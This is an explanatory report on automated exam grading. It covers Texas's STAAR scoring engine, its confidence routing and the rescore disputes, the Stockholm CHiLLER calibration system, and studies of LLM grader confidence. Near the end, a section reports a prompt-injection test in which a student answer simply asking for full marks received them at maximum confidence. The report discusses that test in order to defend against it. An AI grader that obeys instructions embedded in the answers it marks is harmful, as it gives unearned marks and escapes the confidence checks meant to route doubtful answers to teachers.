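A separate model predicts whether the engine's mark will match a human marker's. To build it, Cambium took answers it had kept out of the engine's training and recorded a 1 where the two marks matched and a 0 where they didn't. It then fitted a probit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(match) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

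The x's are patterns in the output of the two marking models, and the b's are weights that make the predictions fit the recorded matches. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. An essay gets one result for ideas and one for conventions. The system puts both results on a common scale and adds them.

The system then converts the result to a percentile by comparing it with the results for the held-back answers to the same question. A percentile of 12 means that about 12% of those answers had lower confidence. Answers below the 10th percentile go to human markers. The percentile is not a calibrated probability, so it doesn't measure how likely the mark is to be right.

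On a grade 7 sentence-rewriting question in spring 2024, the engine's mark matched the human one on 90.4% of the answers that went to people because of low confidence. On a grade 4 reading question that spring, the overall match rate was 72.4%, which works out at about 76% for the answers with high enough confidence to skip human marking. The grade 4 answers that skipped human marking were therefore much more likely to have a mismatch than the grade 7 answers that people marked. A single probability threshold for all questions would have sent more of the grade 4 answers to people, but that might not have helped much, because two human markers agreed on only 67.9% of the grade 4 answers.

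Low confidence sent 16.4% of all answers to human markers, although the percentile threshold was meant to send them only a tenth of the answers to each question. One reason is that Cambium used two versions of the engine and sent an answer to a person if its confidence was low under either one. The original version was trained on earlier trial questions. Cambium then retrained it on some of that spring's answers, which people had already marked, and used the new version to mark everything again.

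The combined share reached 24.3% for grade 7 essays. It could not have exceeded 20% if each version had picked out exactly 10%, so at least one version must have picked out well over 10%. The comparison answers may have been too easy. According to the Texas Education Agency, most of the answers available for retraining were ones on which two human markers had agreed. Ordinary answers would then tend to rank low beside them.

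### Who decides the final mark

Fixed rules first give some answers an automatic zero. About 10% of the remaining answers, chosen at random, go to human markers. Expert markers get unusual answers, such as those with many words that weren't in the engine's training data, or essays for which its two models predict very different marks. Ordinary markers get the low-confidence answers. In all other cases, the engine's mark is final.

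| Route in spring 2024 | Answers | Share | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% | Human marker |
| Unusual answer | 222,471 | 2.3% | Expert marker |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% | Human marker |
| Automatic zero | about 440,000 | about 4.5% | Fixed rule |
| Everything else | about 6.5 million | about 67% | Engine |

People therefore marked 28.2% of the answers, and the computer alone marked the other 71.8% (its coverage), including the automatic zeros. The Texas Education Agency once told districts that about 25% of answers go to people "for various audit purposes". Only the random sample is an audit in the usual sense, since the other answers go to people because they look difficult or odd.

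The markers don't see the engine's mark, which prevents the anchoring that may have affected the Greek teachers. Their mark replaces the engine's. Markers must pass a test on the rubric before they start. Two people read every essay sent for human marking, and an expert steps in if their marks for ideas or conventions differ by more than one point. Only a quarter of the short answers get a second reader.

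Experts gave zero to at least 97% of the unusual answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, and the agency has raised the possibility of no longer sending such answers to people. But in grade 3, experts gave a zero for ideas to only 8% of the essays with unusual marks, and gave more than half of these essays 2 out of 6.

### Zeros that no person sees

Under the rules, an answer gets a zero if it is blank, says little more than "I don't know", consists mostly of repeated text or is mainly in Spanish. An essay also gets a zero if it has fewer than nine words or if at least 80% of it exactly matches the passage, the question or the instructions.

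Automatic zeros were most common among the youngest pupils. In grade 3, 15.7% of essays, or about 56,000, received one, compared with about 10% across all grades. Of all grade 3 essays, 9.6% were too short, 5.4% were mostly copied, and 0.7% were blank, refusals or in Spanish.

Most of these zeros are probably fair. Eight words are too few for an organised essay, and human markers also give zeros for insufficient or copied writing. The copying rule is less clearly fair, because a nine-year-old might quote most of a paragraph and then add a sentence or two of her own. A human marker would notice those sentences and might give her a mark for them.

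The random sample can't show how often this happens, because the system appears to draw it only after removing the automatic zeros. The sample included 8.5% of all grade 3 essays, or 10% of those left after that step. Sending a random 1% of the automatic zeros to human markers would give them about 4,400 more answers to mark and show the agency whether the rules work as intended.

### What the random sample shows

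Texas also has people mark an unusually large random sample of answers, which can reveal mistakes the engine makes with high confidence. Routing by confidence alone would miss these mistakes, because nobody would mark those answers again. The sample gives the agency the kind of blind comparison that the Michigan trial lacked.

| Average for short answers | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
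|---|---|---|
| Two human markers agree | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Engine matches the final human mark | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| QWK, two human markers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| QWK, engine and final human mark | 0.86 | 0.61 |

On the random sample, the engine agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the engine because its marks were compared with the final human mark, which an expert had sometimes corrected, while each human marker was compared with just one other. About a quarter of the short answers in the sample were also used to build the retrained engine. But even if the engine matched the human mark on all of those, its match rate on the rest would be about 83%, close to the rate between human markers.

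Essays are harder for the engine to mark. On the scales used for pupils' results, its ideas mark exactly matched the human one for about 54% of essays, and its conventions mark did so for about 58%. For about one essay in ten, the two ideas marks differed by at least two points out of six. Even so, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was between 0.86 and 0.92 for ideas.

Human markers are also inconsistent. When two people each scored an essay's ideas from 0 to 3, they agreed about 64% of the time. The engine's two models matched the corresponding human markers 66% and 69% of the time. This supports the agency's view that the engine agrees with a human marker about as often as another person would, but that level of agreement doesn't make an individual essay mark very reliable.

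Cambium also compared results by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether pupils were still learning English. The engine met the company's targets for nearly every question in every group. This is useful evidence of fairness, but only for answers that the fixed rules had let through.

### Uncertain answers are hard for people too

Agreement between human markers was about 6 percentage points lower on the low-confidence short answers than on the random sample, while the engine's agreement with human markers was nearly 15 points lower. The confidence score therefore picked out answers that were hard for everyone but especially for the engine, as it should.

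The engine's confidence scores identified the answers on which it disagreed with people only moderately well. Low-confidence answers made up about 19% of the short answers that remained after the random sample, unusual answers and automatic zeros were removed. Calculations from the match rates show that they accounted for about 40% of the disagreements, compared with the 19% that a random selection of the same size would have caught.

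The match rates imply that a person would have disagreed with the engine on 9% or 10% of the 4.6 million short answers for which its mark was final, which is more than 400,000 answers. Perhaps half of these would have received a higher mark from a person, since the engine and the people gave similar marks on average. Not all of these disagreements are errors, because two people would often have disagreed as well.

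A human mark doesn't settle what a difficult answer deserves. When two people read the same low-confidence short answer, they gave it different marks about one time in five. Most such answers had only one reader, so a pupil's result could depend on which marker got the answer. Giving every low-confidence short answer a second reader would have required roughly 800,000 extra readings, but it would have added human effort where human judgement was least certain.

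### Asking for a rescore

If a mark still looks wrong, parents and school districts can ask for a rescore, but the district's testing staff have to submit the request. A person then marks the answer again. In 2025 a rescore cost $50, which the district paid only if the mark stayed the same, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). A rescore could raise a mark but not lower it.

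Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore written answers in reading rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2024 figure calls for some caution because Dallas officials alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year. The state and the district must have counted different things, perhaps by using different units or including different subjects.

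Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that more districts had learned about automated marking and their right to question it. The Texas Education Agency (2025) said that from spring 2026 districts could download all their pupils' written answers at once. This may also have made it easier to find marks to question.

In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading marks, about one for every five requests. The rate was about 28% in 2025, when the agency was still processing requests in late July. A lower rate would be expected if districts are sending in more doubtful cases.

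The fee makes these requests a financial risk. At the 2025 price and the 2026 success rate, a district would pay about $190 in fees for each score that rose. Dallas had a higher success rate in 2025, when 35% of the 5,420 tests it sent in received higher scores, but its unsuccessful requests would still have cost about $176,000. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50. The district sent in 59 tests from his school, and 22 scores rose. Seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it, which spared some of them a remedial class.

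Those results arrived weeks after the school year ended. Pupils in districts that submit no requests may never learn that their marks could have changed.

A review that doesn't depend on requests can reach every pupil. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 Texas pupils gained credit in September 2026 after experts re-marked words, numbers and phrases the pupils had typed in the reading tests. The engine hadn't marked any of these answers, and the agency found the missing credit in its annual check. This kind of check is much better suited than review on request to a fault that affects many pupils at once, like the one a teacher noticed in Massachusetts.

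### Why the rescores can't show whether people or computers mark better

Computers had first marked 58% of the answers whose marks rose in 2026, and people had marked 42%. People mark only about a quarter of all answers, so a human mark was roughly twice as likely to rise as a computer's. This doesn't necessarily mean that people make more mistakes.

However, the system sends human markers the answers that are hardest to mark, and even good markers disagree about those. Districts then choose which marks to question, and they have no reason to question generous ones.

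The published figures also don't show how many requests concerned each kind of mark, so the 58% and 42% don't establish which kind was more likely to rise after a request. If 40,000 of the 64,489 requests were about human marks, about 14% of those marks rose, compared with 32% of the computer's. If 40,000 were about computer marks instead, the rates would be 23% for human marks and 19% for computer marks.

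Some marks would rise on a second reading even if nobody had made a clear mistake. In the 2024 random sample, two people gave different marks for ideas to about 36% of essays. If the second mark were higher in half of those cases, 18% of essays would get a higher mark from another reading. The same calculation gives about 8% for short answers. The overall success rate in 2026 therefore isn't strong evidence that the engine is faulty, especially since districts picked the answers they thought would gain.

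### The agency's case and the districts' case

Cost is one of the agency's main arguments. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that marking by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The extra cost is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading test in spring 2026. The random sample suggests that replacing the engine with a single human marker would not make results much more reliable. If it did, the extra cost might be reasonable, though it is a lot of money for the state.

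The agency also points out that fewer than 0.5% of written reading answers got a new mark in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This is a weak argument, because districts asked for rescoring of fewer than 1% of the answers, so the share that changed was likely to be small however well or badly the engine performed.

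The agency's argument about variation is stronger. An agency official told the superintendent in Alpine, a small West Texas district, that rescoring had changed both human and computer marks because judging writing involves some variation. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing and gave evidence for it in court, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement rather than the marking system.

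The districts became concerned when zeros on written answers jumped after the engine was introduced. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional support centre for schools, defends those zeros on the grounds that pupils had gone off topic or not answered the question. Some districts blamed the engine for low reading scores and sued, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). In July 2025 an appeals court rejected their claim that the test wasn't "valid and reliable", according to ABC13's *State appeals court rules TEA can release 2024 A-F ratings*. The chief justice noted that a rescore can show that a person and the engine gave different scores, but not necessarily which score is right.

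Texas uses STAAR results to grade schools and districts from A to F. Michelle Rinehart, Alpine's superintendent, objects that these grades don't account for uncertainty in the marks. Even if the engine marked as well as a person, ordinary disagreement between markers could change the result for a school near the border between two grades.

The grade 3 results are the most puzzling. In 2025 Dallas sent in roughly 450 grade 3 tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores rose. In nearly 40% of cases, the increase was at least 4 points out of 10. Across Texas, about 70% of rescored grade 3 tests gained points, according to The Dallas Morning News. Districts may have chosen these tests especially well, but they presumably tried to do so in other grades too, with much less success.

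Ordinary variation between markers is unlikely to explain so many large increases. Automatic zeros might explain some of them, because they were most common in grade 3 in 2024 and overturning one could add several points. But the reported figures don't show how many of the raised marks started as automatic zeros. The 2024 random sample showed no large average difference between the engine and people on grade 3 essays, but it left out the automatic zeros and came from a year earlier.

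Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, wants changes that would restore confidence in automated marking, but she does not necessarily want to end it. The agency could start by publishing the 2025 random sample results for grade 3, and whether a machine or a person first marked each answer whose mark later rose.

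## A grading system that hands uncertain answers to the teacher: CHiLLER

The percentile that Texas uses shows which answers the engine is least sure about, but not how likely a mark is to be right. Researchers at Stockholm University have built a system that tries to estimate that likelihood and sends an answer to the teacher when the estimate is low. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in March 2026, and *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) described the second that November, ahead of a conference in February 2027.

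The researchers designed both versions for exams in a master's course on data mining, which means finding patterns in large datasets. They also tested the first version on answers from engineering courses and on science answers from grades 3 to 6 (ages about 8 to 12). All the tests used answers that people had already marked, so the results don't show how the system works in a live exam.

### From possible marks to a confidence score

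The grader is Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024 that anyone can download. It runs on the university's own computers, so students' answers don't go to an outside company. The researchers trained it further on marked answers from earlier exams.

The Stockholm system calculates how likely the model would be to write each mark the question allows, whereas a chatbot asked to mark an answer just writes one. A question worth 3 marks has four possible marks, from 0 to 3. Each gets a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. The closer this number is to zero, the more likely the mark.

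The system then turns the log-likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(mark k) = exp(ℓₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓₖ is the log-likelihood of mark k, and the sum runs over all possible marks. T is the temperature, a single number that adjusts how confident the system is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one spreads them more evenly, and a lower one concentrates probability on the most likely mark. The system chooses the most likely mark and uses that mark's probability as the confidence score. If the score is below the threshold, the teacher marks the answer.

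In an invented example, the model is overconfident, and marks to which it gives 66% confidence turn out to be right only about half the time. A temperature of 2 corrects this:

| Possible mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −7 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Probability before scaling (T = 1) | under 1% | 9% | 66% | 24% |
| Probability after scaling (T = 2) | 2% | 18% | 49% | 30% |

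The mark is 2 in both cases, because dividing every log-likelihood by the same number can't change which one is highest. But at a threshold of 50%, the system would accept the mark before scaling and send the answer to the teacher after scaling.

### Finding the right temperature

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced this use of temperature after finding that newer neural networks were often overconfident. They measured the problem with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

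ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

There are n outputs in total and nₘ in group m. Suppose a system marks 100 answers. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its marks are right, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40, its average confidence is 65% and 55% of its marks are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. In one test by Guo and colleagues, choosing a suitable temperature cut an image classifier's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

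CHiL(L)Grader tries every temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.001 on marked answers kept out of training, and keeps the temperature that gives the lowest ECE.

| Answers | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining, university | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.094 |
| Engineering, university | 1.816 | 0.097 | 0.046 |
| Science, grades 3 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.089 | 0.084 |

The model wasn't confident enough on Raikote and colleagues' course, although they present overconfidence as the main problem. A temperature of 0.337 would raise the 66% in the invented example to 95%. On the engineering answers, the model's confidence had to be lowered instead. A school therefore can't reuse a temperature from one subject in another.

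### What "expert-level" marking means

The first paper's main result is that the system marks 35–65% of answers by itself with a QWK of at least 0.80, which the researchers consider comparable to agreement between human markers. The 35–65% range is partly a design choice, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best agreement on accepted answers while keeping coverage roughly within that range.

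On the data mining exam, the system accepted 46 of 131 test answers (35.1%) and routed the other 85 to a person. QWK was 0.882 on the accepted answers and 0.535 on the routed ones. The accepted grades were off by 0.7 marks on average, compared with 2.2 for the routed ones. The confidence score separated answers that were easier to grade from harder ones.

Despite the QWK of 0.882, fewer than half of the accepted marks appear to match the teacher's exactly. The paper's breakdowns imply that the system matched the teacher's mark on 37 of the 131 answers, and that 16 of those were among the answers it routed to the teacher. That leaves 21 exact matches among the 46 accepted answers, or 46%. Another 20 were one mark off, and five were off by more. One mark out of ten may not matter much, but a student who heard that the marking was "expert-level" probably wouldn't expect more than half of the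 marks to differ from the teacher's.

QWK on the children's answers never reached the headline level. For accepted answers, it was 0.764 after the first round of corrections, with 36% coverage, then 0.410 and 0.715 in the next two rounds. QWK on the engineering answers reached 0.840, but only after the researchers raised the threshold to 0.8, which cut coverage from about 90% to 45%.

Even the children's figures are hard to interpret because the original data contain categories rather than marks. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) lists five: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject. Asked how pupils had separated salt from water, one child wrote, "The water dried up and left the salt." That is easy to compare with the model answer, in which the water evaporated, but it is much less clear how many marks should separate "contradictory"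 from "irrelevant". Hugging Face's *SciEntsBank*, the online copy that the Stockholm researchers link to, also uses the five categories, whereas Raikote and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 4. The QWK therefore depends partly on how the categories were converted to numbers.

### Learning from teachers' corrections

CHiL(L)Grader is also meant to improve with use. When a teacher corrects a routed answer, the correction becomes training data for the next round. A model trained on only a few new examples can lose what it learned before, so the system mixes in older marked answers to similar questions. In one test without this mixing, QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025. That test used a different model from the final system, so the missing older answers may not explain the whole drop.

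Raikote and colleagues report that one round of corrections raised QWK on accepted data mining answers from 0.458 to 0.882. Most of this gain probably came from accepting fewer answers. The system accepted 97.7% of 130 answers in the first round, which left only three for a teacher to correct, and 35.1% in the second. Across all answers, including those routed to a teacher, QWK rose only from 0.705 to 0.719 on questions seen in training, and exact agreement on those questions fell from 41.6% to 30.3%. On new questions, QWK improved more, from 0.365 to 0.474, but was still low.

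The first version also has a practical problem, because it updates its temperature by comparing its marks on the answers it has just accepted with the correct marks. The researchers could do this because they already had a teacher's mark for every answer. In a live exam, no teacher would have marked the accepted answers. Either a teacher would have to mark some of them, or the system would have to treat its own marks as correct, which would make it more confident without making it more accurate.

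The corrections also cover only answers with low confidence, so the model never learns from its confident mistakes. Checking a random sample of accepted answers, as in Texas, would help with both problems.

### What happened to 180 exam answers

For each exam, the teacher marks some of the answers, and CHiLLER uses them to adapt the grader and fit a new temperature before marking the rest. The researchers tested this on 180 answers they had set aside from the spring 2025 data mining exam. They set the threshold at 0.50 before looking at the results, which makes this a fairer test than the first paper's.

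Without any routing, the system's mark would have matched the teacher's on 74.4% of the 180 answers. That means 46 marks were inexact, and 12 of them were off by two marks or more. The paper's percentages imply the following counts:

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Inexact marks among them | Large errors among them | Inexact marks accepted unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 12 of 46 | 8 of 12 | 34 |
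| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 19 of 46 | 9 of 12 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 29 of 46 | 11 of 12 | 17 |

At 0.50, the teacher reads 29 answers and can correct nine of the 12 large errors. A random selection of 29 answers would contain about two of them. This is a good result for so little reading, but because it is based on only 12 errors, the share of large errors the system would catch in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

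The result is much weaker for small errors. The system accepted 27 of the 46 inexact marks, of which 24 were off by one mark and three by more. Even if the teacher corrected every mark it passed to her, 15% of the 180 would still differ from what she would have given. Some of these differences may be matters of judgement, but the paper doesn't report how often two teachers on this course agree.

The confidence score may work this well only because the model had trained on marked answers to the same questions. Cong and colleagues tried a similar score on the children's science answers, using a model without such training. The score did worse than the two other methods they compared, which were asking the model how sure it was and checking whether it gave the same grade several times.

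When CHiLLER routes an answer to the teacher, she sees the suggested mark, its confidence score, and highlights on the words that influenced the mark most. She can also see a draft comment. In the paper's example, the system suggests 1 out of 3 with 34% confidence, only slightly above the 25% each mark would have if all four were equally likely.

Showing the suggested mark at this point seems unwise. The suggestion was wrong for 19 of the 29 routed answers, so a teacher influenced by it, as the Greek teachers may have been, would usually be pushed towards a wrong mark. Hiding the suggestion until the teacher had entered a mark would avoid this.

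### How to choose a threshold

Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 gives the teacher ten more answers to read, seven of which have an inexact mark. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds another 24, ten of which have an inexact mark. The answers added as the threshold rises are therefore less likely to need a correction, but in this range they are still more likely to need one than an answer picked at random from the 180.

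In *Balancing Cost and Quality*, Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) propose deciding first how much error is acceptable. The system then uses answers people have already marked to find the confidence threshold that lets it accept as many answers as possible without exceeding that limit. In tests on short answers in English and Japanese, the final error was usually close to the chosen limit. The method assumes that human markers make no mistakes, so a school that used it should expect somewhat more error than planned.

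For example, a school might decide that no more than 2% of final marks may be off by two or more. If the teacher corrected every large error she saw, a threshold of 0.45 would leave four such errors in CHiLLER's 180 answers (2.2%), 0.50 would leave three (1.7%) and 0.60 would leave one (0.6%). Of these three thresholds, the school would choose 0.50. If its limit were 1%, it would need 0.60, and the teacher would have nearly twice as much to read.

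A school should choose the threshold on one set of marked answers and check it on another. In the first Stockholm paper, the researchers compared thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 for the data mining exam on the same 131 answers that gave the headline result. At 0.5, QWK was higher, at 0.916, but the system accepted only 17.6% of the answers. The researchers settled on 0.4, which doubled the share accepted. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a system look slightly better than it will be on the next exam.

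The same threshold can also have different effects depending on how many marks a question is worth. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. On a 10-mark question, the model may give marks of 7 and 8 a probability of 45% each. The system would send that answer to the teacher, although either mark might be acceptable. On a 1-mark question, the more likely mark always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system would never send an answer to the teacher. Schools with short questions would need a higher threshold.

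### Most of the marking happens first

Raikote and colleagues write that CHiLLER routes only 16.1% of answers to the teacher. That figure covers only the 180 test answers out of the exam's 976. The system needed teachers' marks on the rest, 657 to adapt the grader and 139 to calibrate it.

| Spring 2025 exam | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by a teacher to adapt the grader | 657 | 67.3% |
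| Marked by a teacher to calibrate it | 139 | 14.2% |
| Routed to the teacher | 29 | 3.0% |
| Marked by the system alone | 151 | 15.5% |

A teacher using the system in this way would have marked 825 of the 976 answers, or 84.5%. At one minute per answer, the system would have saved about two and a half hours out of 16. The first batch, which the paper calls "small", was two thirds of the exam.

The saving would be larger in an exam with more answers. If the same 796 answers were enough to prepare the system for an exam with 5,000, the teacher would mark about 1,470 in total, or 29%. A smaller first batch might also be enough, but the researchers didn't report testing one. The size of that batch matters a lot for schools because classes are small. The exam had 45 questions, so teachers marked about 18 answers to each one in advance. In a class of 30, that would leave 12 answers per question,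 and the teacher would still have to read about two of those. The system would mark only about a third of the class's answers by itself.

Computing costs hardly affect this comparison because the expensive part is the teacher's time. Adapting the grader took 16 minutes on one graphics card. Marking the whole exam and writing comments on the routed answers took about another hour. The researchers estimate that the marking and comments would have cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI.

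### Last year's temperature doesn't fit this year's exam

Raikote and colleagues found that a school can't skip the 139 calibration answers by reusing an old temperature. A temperature from earlier years of the same course made the system overconfident on the 2025 exam. When the system is overconfident, more wrong marks clear the threshold, so the teacher sees fewer answers when more review is needed. A school could mistake that drop for an improvement in the system.

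Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the answers used for calibration resemble the ones the system will grade later. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of assumption on images. The researchers fitted temperatures on ordinary images, then blurred or otherwise distorted the images in 16 ways, at five levels of strength. Calibration was good at first, but the error grew considerably as the distortions got stronger. Averaging several separately trained models gave better calibration on the distorted images. Exam answers are very different from blurred photographs, but the reason for the failure is the same. The temperature corrects the errors a model makes on one kind of data, and those errors change when the data changes.

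New questions are one source of such change. Teachers write them all the time, and the first Stockholm system did much worse on them than on familiar ones. Students taught by a different teacher may also phrase their answers differently.

A school can check for this by having a teacher mark just 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the system's marks, then comparing the system's average confidence with how often it was right. If its confidence averaged 85% but only 35 of the 50 marks were right (70%), chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The school could then recalibrate the system before accepting any more of its marks. A check of this size would miss a gap of only a few percentage points.

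### Comments need a separate model

The model that CHiLLER trained to give marks often explained them with unreliable or made-up comments. The researchers therefore used a second, larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to write the comments from the course's slides and lecture transcripts.

For each answer, the system looks up the five passages of course material most similar to the question and answer together. The second model is instructed to say what the student covered, then what is missing for full marks, and to cite the slides or transcript. The teacher can check a citation by opening the slide, which is much easier than judging an unsupported explanation. She reviews every comment before the student gets it, although most marks are released without review.

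If none of the passages is similar enough, the model writes the comment without them and the system labels it as having no source. The label warns the teacher, but the comment is still unsupported. On the 2025 exam the similarity score never fell below 0.40, which is above the cut-off of 0.35, so the exam didn't test this fallback. The paper also doesn't report how many of the new comments were right, and a comment can cite a real slide but still misread the student's answer.

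### An answer that asked for full marks

The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which a student writes instructions to the AI in an answer. A grader with too little training on the exam gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them.

No confidence threshold can catch this, because the system sends only low-confidence answers to the teacher and this one had the highest possible score. More training on the exam may make the trick less effective, though the paper doesn't report how often it works on the fully adapted grader. Pupils would have good reason to try it, and one who succeeded would probably tell friends. Checking a random tenth of accepted answers would miss any single case nine times out of ten. A separate filter that looks for answers containing instructions and sends those answers to the teacher, whatever their confidence score, would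 be a better safeguard.

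## Can a language model tell when its own grade is wrong?

CHiLLER's confidence score worked as well as it did partly because teachers had already marked 796 answers to the same exam. A teacher who gives an answer to an ordinary language model has no such set of marked answers, and needs the model itself to indicate when a grade is doubtful. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, University of Central Florida, March 2026) compared three ways to get this indication. It tested seven models that anyone can download, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

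The models graded long chemistry answers, short answers about electrical circuits, and the children's science answers that the Stockholm team also used. Each grade was a yes-or-no decision on whether an answer met one rubric item.

### Three confidence scores for one answer

In an invented example, a pupil must explain why a puddle disappears on a sunny day, and the rubric requires them to say that the water evaporated. The pupil writes, "The sun soaked it up." The model marks the requirement as met, though many teachers would disagree.

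| Method | Model output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | "Yes", with a confidence of 9 out of 10 | (9 − 1) / 9 = 0.89 |
| Voting | Yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Token probability | 97% probability on "yes", 3% on "no" | 0.97 |

In the asking method, the model rates its confidence in its verdict from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. In the voting method, the model grades the answer five times with some randomness in its output. The majority verdict becomes the final one, and its share of the votes is the confidence score. In the token probability method, the score is the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" when it wrote its verdict. Voting takes five runs of the model, and the other two methods take one each.

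The same threshold works differently for each of these scores. Voting never gives a confidence below 3 / 5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would send no grades to the teacher for review.

### Nearly every score is high

All three methods were overconfident, but asking was the best calibrated. Its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for voting and 0.235 for token probability. Scores from asking and token probability were above 0.8 in 86% of cases, and votes were unanimous in 89.5%.

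Those votes gave an average confidence of about 97%, but the verdicts were right about 74% of the time. This 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of voting's calibration error. A school could remove most of the error by lowering every score by 23 points, but that wouldn't help the teacher choose which answers to read.

To help identify wrong grades, a model's confidence score has to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

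The perfectly calibrated grader from earlier, which reports 81% confidence on every answer, has an AUC of only 0.5. A grader that reported 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but its AUC would be 1, and a threshold between the two numbers would separate every wrong verdict from the right ones.

| Average of four large models | Chemistry | Children's science | Circuits |
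|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, asking | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| AUC, voting | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| AUC, token probability | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.618 |
| Share that could skip review at 10% error, asking | 4% | 31% | 17% |
| Same, voting | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Same, token probability | 0% | 20% | 1% |

None of these AUCs is good. An AUC of 0.64 means that if you pair a right verdict with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence score in about 36 of 100 pairs. Token probability ranked verdicts better than asking the model how confident it was on two of the three datasets, but it was the worst calibrated method on all three.

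Voting did badly because the strictest rule five votes allow is unanimity, and about 90% of verdicts are already unanimous. If more than a tenth of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, there is no stricter threshold to try.

### Is asking practical?

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that simply asking the model is a practical way to identify reliable grades, but acknowledge that strict error limits leave only a modest share to automate. For the chemistry answers, the share is smaller than "modest" suggests. Out of 1,000 judgements, the model could make about 40 on its own, four of them wrong, and a teacher would make the other 960. Because each chemistry question has about seven rubric items, the teacher would still have to open nearly every answer.

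More judgements could skip review on the children's answers, about 310 of 1,000. But 31 of those would be wrong, and many schools would want an error limit below 10%. With a 5% limit, the highest share of judgements that could skip review was 19.5% for any model on any dataset.

Better calibration didn't reliably mean less work either. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, had the lowest calibration error of the seven models, but at a 10% error limit it could handle only about 20% of the children's answers, less than the 31% average for large models. Letting it reason longer made almost no difference to its AUC.

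Asking the model how confident it is in a grade still takes little effort and requires no marked answers. A teacher who plans to read everything could use the scores to decide what to read first, while she is fresh, but they are much less useful for deciding what can go unread.

### Other researchers got more from repetition

Cong and colleagues tested the same three methods on the children's science answers with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the seven models in the Florida experiment. After they recalibrated every confidence score using marked answers, voting had the lowest calibration error at 0.029, followed by asking at 0.051 and token probability at 0.096. Asking's advantage in Florida therefore seems to depend on using raw scores, and a school with a few hundred marked answers might do better with voting. Even after recalibration, voting's confidence was off by 28 points in its worst range.

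The best confidence score Cong and colleagues found combined all three signals with the length of the answer and the marks people had given to similar answers. Their program groups answers by meaning and checks how mixed the human marks are in each group. If people accepted only half of the answers like "The sun soaked it up", a new answer of that kind gets a lower confidence score. This method produced the 90% accuracy on accepted grades mentioned earlier. However, it was trained on human marks for about 456 answers, so some of the information about which grades were doubtful came from people rather than from the model.

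Grading an answer several times and checking whether the grades agree helps a little. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had another model grade children's science answers ten times and accepted a grade only if enough of the ten agreed. A stricter rule cut the share of grades accepted from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised their accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%. These figures imply that the extra grades it set aside were right only about 52% of the time, so a teacher should see them. But nearly a fifth of the accepted grades were still wrong. With five categories instead of two, the strictest rule accepted just 54% of the grades, and 64.1% of those were right.

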